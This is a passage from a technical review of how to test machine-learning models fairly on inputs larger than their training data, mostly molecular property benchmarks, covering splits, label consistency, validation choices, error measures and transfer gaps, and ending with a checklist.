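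Random splits also give steadier results. In the experiments of Fooladi and colleagues, the standard deviation of the change in ROC-AUC was at most 0.03 on every dataset with random splits, but reached 0.11 with UMAP clusters and 0.13 with K-means clusters. The examples in a random test set are nearly independent, so if the standard deviation of the individual errors is about equal to their mean, a test set of 13,000 molecules gives a mean error with a standard error of about 0.9% of its value. Each UMAP test set of Reimer and colleagues is one of seven clusters, so the result can depend heavily on which cluster is chosen, however many molecules it contains.

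A random split requires few decisions beyond the share of test examples. A cluster split requires a fingerprint, a clustering method, a number of clusters and a rule for choosing which ones to hold out. Fooladi and colleagues chose UMAP clusters to make the training and test sets as different as possible, whereas Reimer and colleagues held out the cluster whose size was closest to a fifth of the dataset. This may be one reason why only Fooladi and colleagues found UMAP splits consistently hard. Fernandez-Diaz, Hoang and colleagues describe similar variation in criteria across the field. Size splits need fewer choices, mainly the unit of size and the cutoff, but even these can change what the test measures, as the hydrogen-rich test set of QH9 shows.

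Random splits still need clean data. Reimer and colleagues found 124 repeated entries among the 2,050 in BBBP, and 74 of them had conflicting labels. A random 80/20 split puts two copies of a molecule on opposite sides 32% of the time, so the model has already seen some of the test molecules. Even a precise score doesn't show how well the model handles inputs from elsewhere. *Coverage bias in small molecule machine learning* compares assuming that it does to collecting all the training and test data in one geographical region and then making claims about a model's performance in another.

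## How to run a fair test on larger inputs

A model's error can rise on larger inputs for reasons unrelated to the model. The question may have no answer at that size, the labels may come from a different procedure, or the measure of error may change with size. A fair test rules out these causes or measures their effects. It also fixes in advance which data the developer may use to choose a model's settings, because the choice of data can change the result as much as the choice of model.

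### A question with an answer at every size

Some river-crossing puzzles in the dispute over reasoning models had no solution, so even a perfect model would have failed them. Altabaa and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each task a single definition that applies at every size, such as "are all bits 1?". Before testing a model, researchers can solve the largest test examples with an ordinary program and check that the answers fit within the model's output limit.

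A molecular property may depend on information missing from the model's input. Chen and colleagues compared 21,310 molecules in both Alchemy and QM9 and found that the two datasets' dipole moments differed by 16% on average. They traced the difference to the search for each molecule's stable shape, which can give different results for the same molecule. Eight of the nine networks in their benchmark received no distances between atoms, so they could not tell which shape a label described. Larger molecules usually have more stable shapes, so the resulting error probably grows with size, however good the network is. Giving the network the atoms' positions removes this ambiguity.

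The training data must also contain what a model needs to learn a correct rule. The usual length split of SCAN, the dataset of commands and actions, does not. Its limit of 22 actions removes every example of some combinations of commands from training, and these combinations make up 80% of the test set. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, also trained transformers on splits with higher limits. The table shows median accuracies over five runs. The models in the last two columns use relative positional encodings, and the model in the last column also repeats a single layer instead of stacking different layers.

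| Longest training output (actions) | Standard transformer | Relative positions | Relative positions, repeated layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 24 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 25 | 19% | 31% | 71% |
| 26 | 29% | 61% | 100% |
| 30 | 24% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the limit from 24 to 26 actions raises the best network's score from 12% to 100%, although the longest test outputs still have 48 actions. The network's low score on the usual split therefore comes mostly from combinations missing from the training data. The standard transformer still fails with a limit of 30, and that failure is related to length.

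For total energies, atom counts provide a quick check. A molecule's energy is approximately the sum of a fixed amount for each atom, which depends only on the element. The training data determine this sum for a test molecule only if its atom counts are a weighted sum of the training molecules' counts. Heptane (C₇H₁₆) passes if hexane (C₆H₁₄) and pentane (C₅H₁₂) are in the training data, because its counts are twice those of hexane minus those of pentane. The test acids in GMD's duplication task fail. The training acids all have twice as many hydrogens as carbons, so any weighted sum of their counts does too, but the test acids have less than twice as many.

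A test set can also have gaps. In the size split of QM9 that Eberhard and colleagues use, only training molecules contain fluorine, so good results on the larger molecules don't show whether a model works on larger molecules with fluorine.

### Labels from one procedure

Two datasets can name the same method and still disagree. Alchemy and QM9 both use the B3LYP variant of DFT with the same basis functions, but Chen and colleagues note that the programs define B3LYP differently. For the 21,310 shared molecules, their figures convert to these average differences:

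| Property | Absolute difference (meV) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| HOMO energy | 139 | 2.1% |
| HOMO–LUMO gap | 158 | 2.1% |
| Internal energy | 7,192 | 0.06% |

The difference of 7,192 meV is only 0.06% in relative terms, but it is more than a thousand times the error of the best QMALL networks on QM9. Even for the HOMO energy, a network that predicted QM9's value exactly for each of these molecules would have an error of 139 meV on Alchemy's labels, compared with SchNet's error of 41 meV on QM9.

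The safest way to avoid mismatched labels is to compute them all with the same program and settings. If that is impossible, a control test on molecules from the new dataset that are the same size as the training molecules shows how much error the mismatch adds. In QMALL, the equivariant transformer's error for the LUMO energy rises by about 76 meV, from 17.3 meV on QM9 to 93.6 meV on Alchemy molecules with 12 heavy atoms. The error is already 34 meV on Alchemy molecules with nine heavy atoms, so larger size can explain only about 60 meV of the rise. The control molecules have to go through every step that the large ones do, including any fitted correction of the labels.

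Sometimes only part of a model's output is comparable. Each foundation model for atoms has its own zero point for energy, which depends on its pretraining labels. For foundation models without fine-tuning, Nourollah and colleagues therefore report forces, which do not depend on the zero point, but not total energies.

### Keeping test labels out of the model

The mean and standard deviation used to rescale labels should come from the training examples alone. Including the test labels makes little difference on a random split, because the training and test sets have nearly the same mean. On a size split, the means of an extensive property differ, so including the test labels leaks information about how the property grows with size.

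Corrections fitted to the test labels can do more harm, because they can make a failed network appear to work. Fitting a separate constant for each size would do this for DimeNet++ in QMALL. A correction is fair if the researcher can compute it for any size from the training data. A reference energy for each element meets this condition.

Training on test inputs without their labels is a separate case. In *Is Self-Supervised Pretraining Good for Extrapolation in Molecular Property Prediction?*, Takashige, Suzumura and colleagues (2023) pretrained a network on tasks that need no property values, such as guessing a hidden atom. Adding the structures of the evaluation molecules to this pretraining helped the network rank them. This is legitimate for someone who already has a list of the large molecules to predict, but it is an easier setting. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani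 and Lopez-Paz, 2020) classifies it separately as domain adaptation, and researchers should state which setting they used.

### Four choices of validation data

The developer uses the validation set to decide when to stop training and which learning rate, readout and network size to keep. The molecular benchmarks use four different kinds of validation set.

| Benchmark | Validation data | What it can tune | When it is legitimate |
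|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | 3,951 molecules of the test sizes | Everything, including accuracy at the test sizes | Users will also have labelled large molecules |
| QH9 | 17,495 molecules between the training and test sizes | Behaviour just beyond the training sizes | Users have labels up to the validation sizes |
| QMALL | The QM9 test set | Accuracy on new small molecules | Always for the large molecules, but the QM9 score is no longer clean |
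| GMD | New shapes of the small training molecules | Accuracy on known molecules | Always |

Alchemy's choice lets a developer find out directly which settings work on large molecules. The result then describes a model trained mostly on small molecules and tuned on large ones, and the report should say how many labels for large molecules were used. Without a limit on the use of those labels, a developer could train on them. The Alchemy contest allowed 20 submissions in the final phase, which is strict enough. Suppose 20 equally good models differ only by chance on the 15,760 test molecules, and the standard deviation of the errors on individual molecules is about equal to their mean. The best model's average error would be roughly 1.5% below the average for all 20, or less if the models make large errors on the same molecules.

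QH9's choice resembles forward holdout validation, a method that Takashige and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Xiong and colleagues. In the original version, every validation label is higher than every training label. With size *s* in place of the label, and a separate test set, the condition becomes

$$\max_{\text{train}} s \;<\; \min_{\text{validation}} s \;\le\; \max_{\text{validation}} s \;<\; \min_{\text{test}} s$$

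Without a separate test set, the reported error can be too low. Takashige and colleagues predicted HOMO–LUMO gaps above the training range and reported their network's lowest error at any point in training, which was 0.69 electronvolts, compared with 0.09 within the range. They chose that point using the same molecules they scored, so even 0.69 is an optimistic estimate.

Tests on intermediate sizes miss failures that begin only at larger sizes. In Liu and colleagues' QM40 tests, two potentials performed almost equally on molecules with up to 22 heavy atoms, but one failed badly above 27. A validation set can also become too easy. Eberhard and colleagues consider QH9 saturated because the energy errors of recent networks are more than 100 times smaller than chemical accuracy. They used intermediate-sized QM9 molecules to choose the stage of training, but still needed 75 QM40 molecules to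 choose learning rates.

A developer can get more from intermediate sizes by moving the cutoff. For example, they can train on up to 16 atoms and validate on 17 and 18, then repeat with cutoffs of 18 and 20. A setting that performs best at every cutoff is a safer choice than one that does so only once. After choosing a setting, the developer can retrain on all sizes below the test range.

QMALL and GMD use no labels from large molecules to choose a network, so the choice does not bias their tests on large molecules. However, their methods are weak at choosing between networks. Based on QM9, Zhang and colleagues would have picked the sum readout for DimeNet++ by half a millielectronvolt, but that readout failed on larger molecules. GMD's validation set is even more limited, because it contains no new molecules of any size. Nourollah and colleagues also used it only for the networks trained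 from scratch. They fine-tuned the foundation models for a fixed 2,000 passes over the data, so the two groups differ in their stopping rule as well as in pretraining.

### Model selection under distribution shift

Research on images shows how much the validation data can affect a comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine training methods on seven collections of images. Each collection has several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and the networks train on all domains but one. The developer can then choose settings in three ways:

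- on held-out images from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain is similar;
- by leaving out each training domain in turn, which assumes that the test domain comes from the same wider family of domains;
- on images from the test domain itself, which they call oracle selection.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training images. IRM is a method for ignoring cues whose link to the correct answer changes between domains. Colour is such a cue in Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

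| Validation data | Ordinary training, all seven collections | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM looks no better than ordinary training when both are tuned on validation data from the training domains, but 12 points better when both are tuned on the test domain (oracle selection). Tuning only IRM on the test domain would give it an 18-point lead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings. They accept oracle results only if they are clearly labelled and access to the test domain is limited. Their own oracle runs allowed 20 settings per method and scored models only at the end of training, so nobody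 could use the test domain to decide when to stop.

Leaving out one domain at a time gave the worst average, but Colored MNIST alone accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between it and the usual validation set. The method needs a change for sizes regardless, because sizes have a natural order and image domains don't. Leaving out a middle size tests interpolation, and only leaving out the largest training sizes resembles the final test, which is a reason to use forward holdout.

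Validation on familiar data can also fail because every model passes it. Csordás and colleagues tried three ways of scaling a transformer's input vectors on two tasks, COGS and PCFG. In COGS, the model translates English sentences into logical formulas, and the test set differs systematically from the training sentences. In PCFG, the model applies operations to lists, and the test sequences are longer than those in training.

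| Input scaling | COGS validation | COGS test | PCFG validation | PCFG test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token vectors scaled up | 100% | 78% | 92% | 47% |
| None | 100% | 62% | 97% | 63% |
| Position vectors scaled down | 100% | 80% | 96% | 65% |

On COGS, the validation score cannot distinguish networks whose test accuracies differ by 18 points. Using it to decide when to stop also ends training too soon. The original COGS code stopped training after five validation checks in a row without improvement, and test accuracy was 35%. When Csordás and colleagues turned off only this rule, accuracy rose to 65%. Their improved networks reached 81%, but they had studied test accuracy during training to diagnose the problem, so that figure is not a blind result.

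Training for longer does not always improve results on larger inputs, and can make them worse. Takashige and colleagues' network had its lowest extrapolation error within the first ten of 80 training passes, and Vasylenko and colleagues' language models got worse on long texts late in training. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) likewise reports that models from stages of training with high validation accuracy often do badly on the test domain, and suggests that misleading correlations shared by the training and validation sets may be the cause.

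Csordás and colleagues ask dataset builders to provide a second validation set that differs from the training data in the same way as the test set but is easier. This is simple to do for longer sequences. If the training sequences have up to 20 tokens, for example, the validation sequences could have 21 to 30 and the test sequences 40 or more.

### Choosing a measure of error

Validation should use the measure that matters in practice. On COGS and on CFQ, where the task is to translate questions into database queries, Csordás and colleagues found that loss and accuracy on the unfamiliar examples both rose during training. This can happen when a network gets more answers right but becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes. A developer who selected by loss would stop early and keep a less accurate network.

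Matrix predictions have the same problem. *Enhancing the Scalability and Applicability of Kohn-Sham Hamiltonians for Molecular Systems* (2025) reports that a loss based on the reference orbitals raised QHNet's error per matrix entry on QH9 by 52% but lowered its error in the energies of the occupied orbitals by 9%. Sun and colleagues found that further training with the usual loss had the reverse effect on both the random split and the size split. An average over entries is also a poor way to compare errors across sizes, as the QH9 results showed.

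For energies, the main choice is between reporting the total error and the error per atom. The way individual atoms' errors combine determines how each measure changes with system size. The table shows three simplified cases, in meV.

| Source of error | Total, 20 atoms | Total, 80 atoms | Per atom, 20 atoms | Per atom, 80 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meV for every atom, all in the same direction | 20 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
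| 1 meV for every atom, in random directions | 4.5 | 8.9 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 20 meV for the whole molecule | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.25 |

The error per atom falls in two of these cases even though the model has not improved. The total error rises in two cases even though the model is just as accurate for each atom. Chemical accuracy, 43 meV, refers to the total error, so a model with a steady error of 1 meV per atom meets it at 40 atoms and misses it at 50. Reporting both errors and the number of atoms lets readers work out which pattern applies.

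Averages over a range of sizes can also hide choices about how to weight and compare errors. Nourollah and colleagues average force errors over all atoms in the test set, so tridecane, with 41 atoms, counts 1.8 times as much as heptane, with 23. They also summarise each network by the ratio of its test error to its error on familiar molecules. On the alkanes, fine-tuned UMA has a better ratio than MACE, although MACE's force error on the long chains is a third of UMA's.

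For sequences, whole-sequence accuracy counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, then the accuracy on an answer of *n* tokens is

$$A(n) = q^{\,n}$$

If a model has an independent chance *q* = 0.99 of getting each token right, its chance of getting every token right is 82% at 20 tokens and 37% at 100, the same kind of fall as with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Taking the *n*th root of the accuracy at *n* tokens gives the implied accuracy per token. If a model scores 82% at 20 tokens and 20% at 100, its implied accuracy per token has dropped from 0.990 to 0.984, so it has become slightly worse at each token.

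A fixed pass mark becomes stricter as answers get longer. Altabaa and colleagues use whole-sequence accuracy for binary addition and require 90%. A model can meet this with an error rate of 1.3% per token on eight-token answers, but needs a rate of about 0.04% on 256-token answers. The stricter standard is reasonable, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, but a falling score does not by itself show that the model has stopped following the rule for addition.

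A single recurring mistake can also reduce whole-sequence accuracy to zero. Csordás and colleagues cite experiments by Newman and colleagues on SCAN's length split, in which a network scored 0% when it had to decide where its answer ended and 53% when the test supplied the correct length. The 53% score helps diagnose the failure but should not replace the 0% score, because a user does not know the correct length.

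Some methods reject predictions they identify as unreliable. Eberhard and colleagues trained networks on molecules with at most 150 electrons from the QMugs dataset and tested them on molecules with up to 660. The two best methods had average energy errors of 5.7 and 15 meV over all predictions. Rejecting fewer than 0.4% of predictions reduced the lowest average error to 1.9 meV, so those few predictions accounted for most of the original average. A report should give the share of predictions rejected at each size and the error with and without them.

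### Baselines, repeated runs and a curve over sizes

A model's error is hard to judge without a trivial baseline for comparison. *mlGW* (2026) predicts corrections that convert DFT orbital energies to more accurate ones from a method called GW. On 5,000 held-out QM9 molecules, a straight line fitted to the DFT energy alone has errors of 159 meV for the HOMO and 276 meV for the LUMO. The network's errors are 14.3 and 16.5 meV, so it has clearly learned something the line cannot capture. A test on larger inputs needs this comparison at every size, because a baseline may get better or worse as inputs grow. Suitable baselines include the training average for an intensive property, a fixed energy per element for total energy, and the most common answer for a yes-or-no task.

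A fair test also sets up the baseline as carefully as the new method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ordinary training as their baseline, with a modern network, strong data augmentation and a proper search over settings, and it beat the published results on four standard datasets. None of the eight alternatives they tested under the same conditions beat its average by more than one point.

Repeated runs should vary every random choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, because a method can come out ahead through a lucky search for settings. They trained 45,900 networks in total. Few groups can train that many, but tests on larger inputs need at least several runs with different seeds, because runs that agree at the training sizes can diverge on larger ones. The report should give the spread and the number of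 failed runs as well as the average.

Results at each size, unlike one average over all large inputs, show whether the error grows steadily, jumps where the dataset changes, or rises sharply beyond some size. A plot of error against size should include the training sizes and give the number of test examples at each point, since the largest sizes often have the fewest.

For pretrained models, readers need to know what input sizes the pretraining data contained and whether it included the test inputs. *mlGW* notes in a table comparing methods that one of them, ViSNet, also used DFT-level pretraining data. Without that note, readers could mistake an advantage in data for a better design.

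### Separating harder inputs from poor transfer

Measuring the transfer gap takes two trained networks and three tests. Suppose one network trains on 10,000 small molecules and the other on 10,000 large ones. Both networks have the same design and get the same amount of tuning, and the same program computes all the labels.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error (meV) |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | New small molecules | 20 |
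| Large molecules | New large molecules | 35 |
| Small molecules | New large molecules | 90 |

With *E* for the error and *S* and *L* for small and large, the rise from 20 to 90 meV splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E_{S\to L}-E_{S\to S}}_{70} \;=\; \underbrace{\left(E_{L\to L}-E_{S\to S}\right)}_{15} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(E_{S\to L}-E_{L\to L}\right)}_{55}$$

Large molecules are harder even for a network trained on them, which accounts for 15 of the 70 meV. The other 55 meV is the transfer gap, which comes from training only on small molecules. Without the second network for comparison, researchers would attribute the full 70 meV to poor extrapolation.

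The split depends on how error is measured. If the small molecules have 20 atoms and the large ones 40, the three errors per atom are 1.0, 0.875 and 2.25 meV. By this measure, large molecules are slightly easier than small ones when the network is trained on the size it is tested on, and the transfer gap (2.25 − 0.875 = 1.375 meV) is larger than the whole rise in error (2.25 − 1.0 = 1.25 meV).

Chance also affects the result. If the error varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 meV, the gap between two networks trained once each has a standard error of about 14 meV. Training each network five times reduces this to about 6 meV. A gap of 55 meV is clear either way, but a gap of 15 meV would need the repeated runs.

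Training sets with the same number of molecules can take different amounts of computing time to label. If computing time grows with the cube of molecule size, labelling one 40-atom molecule takes as long as labelling eight 20-atom ones, so 1,250 large molecules take as long as 10,000 small ones. If a network trained on those 1,250 had an error of 110 meV on large molecules, small molecules would still be the better choice for the same computing time, despite the transfer gap. Comparing equal numbers of molecules isolates the effect of molecule size in training, but someone deciding what to label can use a comparison at equal computing time.

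A large transfer gap can have different causes. The small molecules may lack certain chemical groups, or the readout may be wrong for the property. Finding the cause takes further experiments that change one of these at a time.

### Checklist

- Confirm that every test input has a correct answer that the model could produce from what it receives.
- Check that the training data contain the elements, combinations and variation that a correct rule needs.
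- Compute all labels in the same way, and add a same-size control if the datasets differ.
- Take scales, reference energies and corrections from the training data only.
- State which validation data chose the settings and the stopping point, and label any use of the test sizes.
- Report total and per-atom errors, or whole-sequence and per-token accuracy.
- Compare with a simple baseline at every size.
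- Repeat training with several seeds and plot the results against size.
- Disclose the sizes covered in pretraining.
- Train a second network on large inputs, if labels allow, and report the transfer gap.
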